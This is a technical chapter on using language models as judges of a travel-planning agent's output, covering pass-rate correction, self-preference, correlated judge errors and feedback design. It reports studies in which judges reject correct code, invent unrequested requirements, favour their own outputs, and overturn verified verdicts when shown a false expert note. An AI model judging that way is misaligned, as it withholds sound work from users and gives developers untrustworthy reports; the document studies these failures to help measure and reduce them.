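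A developer also learns less from several plans for the same traveller than from the same number of plans for different people. Ren and Ahn showed this by splitting the users of their business-analysis agent into two random halves 4,000 times. Nothing differed between the halves, yet a test that treated every exchange as independent reported at least one difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. When they grouped exchanges by user and adjusted the thresholds, the figure fell to 4.5%. A developer who compares two versions of a judge should take the same precautions and run both on the same labelled plans.

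### Correcting a measured pass rate

A team may also use the judge to estimate what share of all plans are sound. The share that the judge passes is a biased estimate. If the true share of sound plans is $\theta$, the judge passes a share

$$p=(1-F)\theta+(1-D)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-(1-D)}{D-F}$$

With the rates above, if the judge passes 72% of a new batch, then

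$$\theta=\frac{0.72-0.30}{0.70-0.10}=0.70$$

The judge passes some faulty plans and blocks some sound ones. Here the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the share of plans it passes is close to the share that are sound. But if only half the plans were sound, the judge would pass 60% of all plans.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged outputs and the human labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values.

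With 1,000 new plans and the original 100 labels, the travel planner's interval is wide, running from about 54% to 82%. If people instead labelled 100 of the new plans, found 70 sound and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 60% to 78%. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally accurate on sound and faulty outputs is worth using for this purpose only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. Just above that level, it helps only when about half the outputs are sound. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A team may therefore get a better estimate of its pass rate by labelling a fresh sample by hand, but it still needs the judge to decide about each plan at run time.

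The raw figures mislead most when what is being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of real matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. At those rates, the correction turns a raw figure of 5% into about 2%, but hardly changes a raw figure of 20%. A judge with a low detection rate can instead make failures look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge in a deployed system that handles customers' transactions, and estimated that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags no failures, the team still knows very little about how often the system fails.

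The correction also assumes that $D$ and $F$ are the same for the new batch as for the labelled plans. That is reasonable if the new batch contains more faulty plans of the same kinds, but a new generator may make errors that the judge is worse at finding. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. $D-F$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers.

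| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with one set of rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 points (interval −63.5 to +52.8) |

The correction divides by $D-F$, so a small $D-F$ magnifies any error in the rates. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. Its estimate had the right direction but put the difference at 14.9 points. A new generator therefore needs new labels. When only the judge changes, the old labels remain valid, and developers can run the new judge on the same plans.

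*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, reports such numbers sensibly. It counts the violations that code can verify, applies the correction only to the judge's contribution, and presents the corrected total as a secondary check beside the uncorrected one.

### What tuning can achieve

The automatic annotator that Cemri and colleagues used to count failures in multi-agent systems shows how much a few examples can help. Three experts developed the definitions for MAST, their list of failure types, by labelling five traces at a time and revising the definitions after each round. Over three rounds, they spent about ten hours on resolving disagreements alone and reached an average kappa of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions to OpenAI's o1 model and compared its labels with expert labels they had held back.

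| | Definitions only | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Detection rate | 62% | 77% |
| Precision | 68% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose by only five points because most failure types are absent from most traces, so "no" is usually the correct answer. Kappa is a better measure of the gain. The test was small, since the experts' published labels cover only 21 traces. The researchers also report a kappa of 0.79 on two systems they had not used before. That figure measures agreement among people, so it shows that people could apply the definitions to new systems, but not how well o1 did so.

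Rewriting the instructions had less effect in Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The judge scored 54 code directories on a five-point scale, and Wahi revised its prompt over six rounds.

| Round | Change | Exact matches with the reference | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
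| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewording the criteria did not improve the judge's agreement with people. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, requiring the judge to write its reasons before giving a number. Wahi concludes that constraining the output works better than advising the judge what to value. That may be right, and the change is easy to try, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The sixth round's 51.9% is 28 matches out of 54 directories, compared with 25 in the first round and 23 in the fifth, and each figure comes from a single run.

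The reference scores are also a problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match those engineers scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. Wahi acknowledges this and admits that the paper argues against this kind of arrangement.

Wahi also tuned a prompt on 15 directories until it matched the human scores 80% of the time. On all 54 directories, it matched 51.9% of the time. Some of that drop may come from the switch to model-made labels, but a drop is expected when someone keeps adjusting a prompt to fit a few examples. The 80% measures how well the prompt fit the directories used to tune it.

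### How current judges compare with people

When people disagree about what counts as a fault, a better judge can't settle the matter. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models abandon a position when someone argues against it. Two people labelled the same 30 replies and agreed with a kappa of only 0.40. The judge agreed with each of them slightly more, at 0.41 and 0.47. Most of its disagreements with the human labels concerned replies that partly gave way, so the remedy is to define giving way more clearly.

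On clear yes-or-no questions, the best model judges of spring 2026 came close to human accuracy. Peng and colleagues asked 18 models whether research reports and the records of coding agents met particular criteria. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally. The last row shows how well people's independent labels matched the final labels, which the researchers settled after rechecking disagreements.

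| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a judge with less careful criteria would probably do worse. The three models also made different mistakes, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, GPT-5.4 was too lenient, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

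Peng and colleagues also varied how they used the judges. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on those records, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts from the same judge helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, since voting can't remove an error the judge makes every time.

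Later judges agree with people even more closely on some tasks. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a person gave the same answer on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Two runs of the judge differed from each other almost as often as either differed from the person. But the same judge's agreement with people can vary by question. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer's claims were faithful to the reference and 0.67 for its overall quality. Developers of the travel planner should therefore measure agreement separately for the check for steep climbs and the check on tone.

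A judge can also be wrong when it is highly confident. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 had at least 90% confidence in 2,512 verdicts on the hard part of a benchmark for choosing the better of two answers, and 123 of them (4.9%) were wrong.

People still have an advantage on more subjective qualities. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change. Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than one person's rating. The reanalysis instead compared each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. On how well commit messages described a change, people scored 0.65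 on a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.45 for GPT-5.5.

A judge can appear better than people on the items people dispute most because of how those items are selected. For disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was above 0.4, while people's agreement with one another was near zero. The researchers had selected those summaries because people disagreed about them, so low human agreement was inevitable. When they put one human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries, that rater appeared to have a similar advantage.

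### Bias-bounded evaluation

Developers can test one property of a judge without human labels, namely whether its scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, turn this test into a formal guarantee. They take a fixed batch of outputs, alter some in ways that should not affect the score, and measure the typical shift $\Delta$ (a root-mean-square average). They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add a little random noise. For a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the adjusted scores $M$ satisfy

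$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big]\le\delta$$

where $D$ is now the original batch and $D'$ is the batch with one output altered. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, an irrelevant change of the tested kind moves the scores by more than half a point at most 1% of the time. In experiments with four older judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

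The guarantee requires $\tau>\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$, so with these settings $\Delta$ must be below about 0.035. If reformatting a travel plan typically shifts its score by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the method would have to shrink the scores to less than 18% of their original spread. That leaves at most 0.7 points between the worst possible plan and the best, and a tolerance of half a point covers most of that range. Shrinking also reduces the real differences between plans as much as it reduces the bias, so it doesn't help the judge tell sound plans from faulty ones, and even a judge that gave every plan a 3 would easily meet the guarantee.

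Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. Their guarantee applies to one batch and to the kinds of change they measured, and it extends to other biases only if those are no larger than the measured ones. It can also fail if they tested too few changes and underestimated $\Delta$. The travel planner's developers could still use the measurement without the adjustment. If reformatting a plan often turns a pass into a fail, the judge has a defect, and the developers can find it before anyone labels a plan.

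## How one language model misjudges another

A judge's verdict on a plan shouldn't depend on the plan's format or author. But language models often rate their own outputs higher than the quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference. If the travel planner uses the same model to write and judge its plans, the evaluator may approve plans with the faults it is supposed to catch.

### Telling self-preference from quality

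A judge may score its own outputs higher than another model's because it favours itself or because its outputs are better, so comparing the scores is not enough to show self-preference. If a model gives its own travel plans an average of 8 out of 10 and another model's plans 7, the one-point gap could have either cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Surface* that Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. When Llama judged the same pairs, it preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Comparing only Qwen's and Llama's judgments would suggest instead that Qwen favoured itself.

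Chen and colleagues call the panel's verdicts "gold judgements" and define the DBG score as

$$\text{DBG}=\text{win rate the judge gives itself}-\text{win rate the gold judgements give it}$$

A positive score suggests self-preference. Qwen's score is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 points. The gold judgements also come from language models, and on 100 test pairs they agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

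A judge can also get a high DBG score because it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If a model's answers should win one comparison in ten, but the model judges those comparisons by picking winners at random, its answers will win 50% of them. Its DBG score will be 40 points even though it doesn't favour its own answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings and a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. In simplified form, it is

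$$\text{judge's score}=\delta+\beta\times\text{human score}+\gamma\,[\text{own output}]+\lambda\,[\text{same family}]+\text{error}$$

$\delta$ is how high the judge's scores are in general, and $\beta$ is how closely they follow the human ratings. The bonus $\gamma$ applies only to the judge's own outputs, and $\lambda$ only to outputs from other models in its family (the same developer and line). If $\delta=0$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the judge scores an answer that people rate 0.5 at 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and at 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

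The researchers fitted this model to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, but a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which ranked higher.

A developer can subtract the estimated bonus from later scores. This corrects the scores on average but doesn't show which faulty plans the judge overrated. The method also assumes that people and the judge share any other preferences, such as for long answers. If only the judge favors long answers and its own are long, the estimated bonus will wrongly include the effect of length.

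### How much is ordinary error?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked how much apparent self-preference comes from judges being bad at hard questions. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then kept the judge and the rival's answer, but replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's. The difference is

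$$\Delta=P(\text{votes for its own worse answer})-P(\text{votes for another model's worse answer})$$

The judge has no answer of its own to favor in the second comparison, so its mistakes there are not due to self-preference. The middle column below can be derived from the other two.

| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
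| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. About half of the earlier results the researchers reproduced lost statistical significance.

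The baseline also changes which models look biased. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a DBG score of 41.7 points and concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But the table shows that this small model voted almost at random, whoever wrote the answer, so its high DBG score probably reflects an inability to judge answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' results, the remaining preference tended to be stronger in larger models. They tested mostly models from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% may not hold for current ones.

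### Preference that remains after adjustment

Two later studies kept the answer the same and changed the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open-weight models to answer 194 prompts and compare the answers in pairs. No model judged its own answers, so the study measured family preference. The table shows how often the judges favored answers from Qwen, the strongest family, and Yi, the weakest.

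| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the judge of the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| That judge's average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other judges' average support for the same answers | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Raw comparison (first row minus second) | +16.0 | −0.4 |
| Same answers, different judges (first row minus third) | +7.6 | +7.6 |

With the answers held constant, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the pairs as a control barely changed this effect, although the two annotators often disagreed. The raw comparison makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Across the four families, the raw figures closely followed the quality of the answers (a correlation of 0.95).

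Familiar wording may explain part of this preference. The judges assigned each word fragment in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

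Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested more recent models on medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure was

$$\text{rank bias}=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from the answer's own author}$$

On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B (0.32). Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also rated them highly, and its bias was 0.97. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of its rivals' and still had a bias of 0.73.

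The ranking method exaggerates the effect slightly. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If all eight judges had the same bias, this would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

Hiding the authors' names didn't reduce the bias. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions).

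These results conflict less with Roytburg and colleagues' than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues counted only votes for a judge's own inferior answers, mostly from older models. The two later studies counted any tendency to rate an answer, good or bad, higher than other judges do. They may also have counted factual agreement between writer and judge as preference. A model that is wrong about a drug's dose may write the wrong dose and later approve it because of the same error. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so it is unclear how often the favourable rankings were medically wrong.

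The travel planner's developer needs to know how many of its own model's faulty plans the judge passes. The developer could give the judge 100 of these plans, along with 100 from a different model that people have marked as having similar faults. If the judge passes 40 of the first group and 30 of the second, about ten percentage points may be self-preference and the other 30 are ordinary errors. A judge from another model family might remove the ten, but reducing the 30 will take better evidence or a better judge. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 23 points, so the developer should label more plans before paying for a second model.

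Rewriting the answers in a common style can also help. When Chen and colleagues had another model do this, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. In the travel planner, though, the rewriting model might fix or introduce a fault, and the judge would then assess a plan the traveller never receives.

### Two judges can miss the same fault

A second judge helps only when it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two judges miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of faulty plans, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means they are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss as

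$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Take two judges that each miss 30% of faulty plans. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss $0.3\times0.3=9\%$. With a correlation of 0.39, they both miss

$$0.09+0.39\times0.21\approx17\%$$

Out of 200 faulty plans, one judge would miss 60. Adding a second judge would cut that to 18 if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, but with correlated errors about 34 would still get through. The second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge flags 10% of sound plans and their false alarms have the same correlation, a system that blocks any plan that either judge flags would block about 15% of sound plans.

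The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

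At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A majority vote of all nine judges was slightly more accurate than the best single judge on the first dataset (72.0% vs. 71.8%), but less accurate on the other two (77.7% vs. 84.2% and 88.7% vs. 91.2%). When all nine agreed on the first dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall, though people disagree on many of the items and this could have made the judges look more alike than they would on clearer questions. Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of choosing the better answer.

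In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

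Choosing judges from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using small classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

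By the formula, if the two travel judges each miss 30%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's miss rate to 20% reduces them to 9.8%. Giving both judges the map data may therefore prevent more shared misses than choosing them from different companies.

Errors may overlap less on other tasks, as they did among the three best judges in Peng and colleagues' tests. A developer with labelled plans can measure the overlap by counting the faulty plans that both judges pass.

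Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no labels. The developer asks each judge, in separate calls, whether "Friday's route has a climb steeper than 10%" is true and whether "Friday's route has no climb steeper than 10%" is true. Exactly one of the statements is true, so if both judges accept both statements, they have made the same error. Suppose two judges both accept the false statement in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those ten they also accept the true one. The test detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, where both judges reject the true statement and so give consistent but wrong answers. Judges can therefore do well on the test and still share errors.

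### Order and length

The order in which a judge receives two plans can decide which one wins. Awuni and colleagues had every judge compare each pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2. If a judge picks its preferred plan with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, the chance of a reversal is $2p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate means the order is affecting the verdict.

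Developers can run the same test on their own judge by swapping the order of the plans. Counting a comparison as a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order prevents a plan from winning just because it came first, but it also discards real preferences. With Gemma 2, nearly four comparisons in five would end in a tie. This problem doesn't arise when the evaluator judges one plan at a time, as it does when deciding whether to release a plan.

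Longer answers also tend to score better. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This may be partly deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared after the researchers accounted for human ratings. To test whether a judge rewards length itself, a developer can add a page of accurate but irrelevant facts about Lisbon to some failed plans and check whether any now pass.

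### Rejecting correct work

Asking a judge to explain faults and repair them can make it find faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a programming task and either a correct or a faulty solution. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, and another also asked for an explanation. The fullest prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

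| Faulty code passed / correct code rejected | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |

Asking for a repair made all three models stricter on both faulty and correct code. GPT-4o went from rejecting about a quarter of the correct programs to rejecting nearly three quarters. These models are old, so a current judge will probably reject at different rates, but the test is easy to repeat. A developer needs a set of plans that people have marked as sound and two versions of the judge's prompt, one that asks for a repair and one that doesn't.

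Across the five models, the stated reason for 48% of the mistaken rejections was that the code's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain. In the travel planner, the evaluator might similarly fault a hotel for having no breakfast when the traveller never asked for any.

Jin and Chen address mistaken rejections by having a program test both the original code and the proposed repair. If both pass and behave the same, the repair was unnecessary, and the program overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the repair fails. Averaged over the five models, this reduced mistaken rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but the share of faulty code accepted rose slightly for most models.

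Much of that gain probably came from the tests, which included the benchmark's own. Code that passes thorough tests needs a judge less, so the remedy would help less where the tests are weak. The travel planner could still use the idea for complaints that code can check. If the judge proposes replacing the walk to the castle with a flatter one, code can compare both gradients with the traveller's limit. If the original walk was within the limit, the complaint is false.

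Separating the two requests may also help. The system could ask only for a verdict in one call, then ask for an explanation and repair in a second call only if the first rejects the plan. Jin and Chen didn't test this arrangement, but their figures suggest that GPT-4o's first call would wrongly reject about 26% of correct programs instead of 73%.

### Confirmation bias in judges that use tools

A judge with tools can check the facts and still change its verdict to match what someone else has said. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four judges that could run code, query databases and open files. The judges assessed agents' work on five sets of tasks, such as moving records between databases and fixing software. The researchers took each judge's majority verdict from three runs, then ran the judge three more times with a note claiming that a domain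 expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the work because the note said it was incomplete. In between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the note. These judges were also more likely to defer in the runs where they investigated longest, so telling them to look harder may not help.

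A note that asserted a fault influenced the judge far more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

A developer can repeat the experiment on labelled plans by adding a false note that contradicts the judge's usual verdict and counting how many correct verdicts change. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

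| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note made wrong | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass to check that each failure cites evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, but it also made the judge ignore correct notes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 plans and every note contradicts it, the warning preserves about ten correct verdicts and prevents about four corrections. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it may work less well on other kinds.

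The safest course for the travel planner is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt and combine them with the judge's verdict afterwards in code. If a first check reports that the hotel has no lift, the system can ask the judge to look up whether the hotel has one. This directs the judge to the possible problem without telling it what to conclude.

### Is it circular for a model to judge a model?

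Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) object to model judges in principle. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, they argue that a model's approval of another model's claim gives no new reason to believe it. On their account, a step adds support for a claim only if it brings in a new observation or a rule for reasoning from observations that has been independently shown to be correct. A database query brings in an observation and a calculator applies an established rule, but a language model only produces another claim.

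Romanchuk and Bondar assume a system that treats the outputs of models and tools as the same kind of claim, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets claims generated by models affect how far it trusts other claims. Suppose one model writes that Friday's walk suits the traveller, and a tool passes this to a second model, which agrees. The system then treats the agreement as evidence, although neither model has checked a map. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that such a system can justify its claims with more claims of the same kind. They say that neither a better judge nor calibration, which adjusts a judge to match known results, can solve this.

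The warning is sound under those assumptions. But their own definition allows a reply, because human labels are new observations about the judge. The labels show how often its verdicts are right, without relying on its opinion of its own reliability. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 labelled plans were faulty, but only six of the 78 that the judge passed were. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a similar plan is faulty from 20% to about 8%.

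People often rely on fallible opinions once they know how often they are right, as a hospital may do when it acts on a radiologist's reading of a scan. A judge's verdict on a new plan can be used in the same way, even though, as Romanchuk and Bondar could point out, it is still generated text and not an observation of the hill. Their argument also does not account for a judge's ability to check a plan against facts it already has. A judge that compares a route with the map data may notice a steep climb that the generator missed, and it can quote the data so that someone else can confirm the climb.

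The reply depends on where the labels come from. If another model supplies them, as with Chen and colleagues' gold judgements, that model's judgements need support too, which only a comparison with people's judgements or recorded facts can provide. The labels also apply only to plans like those people checked, so a judge that has proved reliable on city breaks may still be unreliable on hiking trips.

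Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is to label each tool by what it does and never to store a model's output as an observation. The travel planner can do this by storing the hotel's database record as a fact and the judge's verdict as an opinion, along with the passages the judge quoted and its measured error rates. If a traveller later complains about the climb, the developers can see whether the map data was wrong or the judge misread it.

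## Writing feedback that the generator can use

When the evaluator rejects a plan, the generator has to repair it using a feedback report. If the report is vague or wrong, the generator may change the wrong thing. Even when the report is clear and correct, some generators can't carry out the repair it describes.

### What a report can contain

| Content | Example for the Lisbon plan | What the generator must still work out |
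|---|---|---|
| A bare score | 6 out of 10 | What is wrong, and where |
| Free-text criticism | The budget looks tight, and Friday seems tiring | Which requirement failed, and by how much |
| A named requirement | Failed: total cost of at most €1,200 | Where the extra cost comes from |
| Quoted evidence | The line "2 nights, €480", beside the dates Thursday to Sunday | How to bring the cost down |
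| A proposed repair | Choose a hotel with a lift at €220 a night or less | Which hotel to choose |

A report can combine several of these. Each addition leaves the generator less to guess but gives the evaluator another chance to be wrong. A score that is off by one point does little damage, but a mistaken instruction to change hotels can spoil a sound plan. The evaluator should also reach its verdict before it writes a repair, since Jin and Chen found that judges rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked them for corrected code.

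### A poor report and a good one

The original Lisbon plan charges for two hotel nights instead of three, so it shows a total of €1,020 when the trip costs €1,260. It also includes a steep walk on Friday. A poor report on this plan might read:

> Score: 6/10. This is an appealing plan with a lovely mix of sights. However, the budget may be a little tight, and some activities might not suit everyone. Breakfast doesn't seem to be included, and the flight times could be better. Please revise the plan.

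A good report might read:

> 1. The plan failed the check that the total cost is at most €1,200. It lists "2 nights, €480", but Thursday to Sunday is 3 nights. At the recorded rate of €240, the hotel costs €720 and the trip €1,260. Choose a hotel with a lift at €220 a night or less.
> 2. The plan failed the check for no steep climbs. The traveller wrote "I can't manage steep climbs", but Friday's walk up through the Alfama to the castle has gradients of up to 14% on the map. Choose a flat outing, such as the riverside at Belém.
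>
> The flights, the dates and the hotel's lift passed. Keep the flights and the plans for the other days.

The remark that the budget "may be a little tight" is nearly useless to the generator, which could reasonably leave the budget unchanged because its own figures show €180 to spare. The good report identifies the missing night and gives the true total, so the generator can find which of its inputs was wrong.

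"Some activities might not suit everyone" could refer to anything in the plan, so the generator might drop a harmless museum visit and keep the uphill walk. The good report identifies the walk and quotes the wish that the walk conflicts with.

The poor report also includes complaints about breakfast and flight times, which the traveller never mentioned. A generator that acts on these complaints may pick a more expensive hotel or flight and push the total further over the limit.

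The good report proposes a nightly price limit, calculated by subtracting the €540 for flights from €1,200 and dividing by three. The generator can then search the database for any hotel that fits, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. The report's last two sentences protect the parts of the plan that already work, which a generator can easily damage while editing the rest.

### What happened when generators acted on a judge's reports

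Kumar and colleagues measured such damage with IFEval, a public set of instructions with requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet a total of 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and each model then revised its own once, with the instruction still in the prompt. A program counted the requirements met before and after revision. The researchers did not use a judge for this count because it might have shared the first judge's errors and scored them as improvements.

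One judge received only the response, and another received both the response and the instruction. In a control condition, the researchers gave the generator no report and only told it to revise. In another condition, they gave it a perfect defect list from the checking program. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision.

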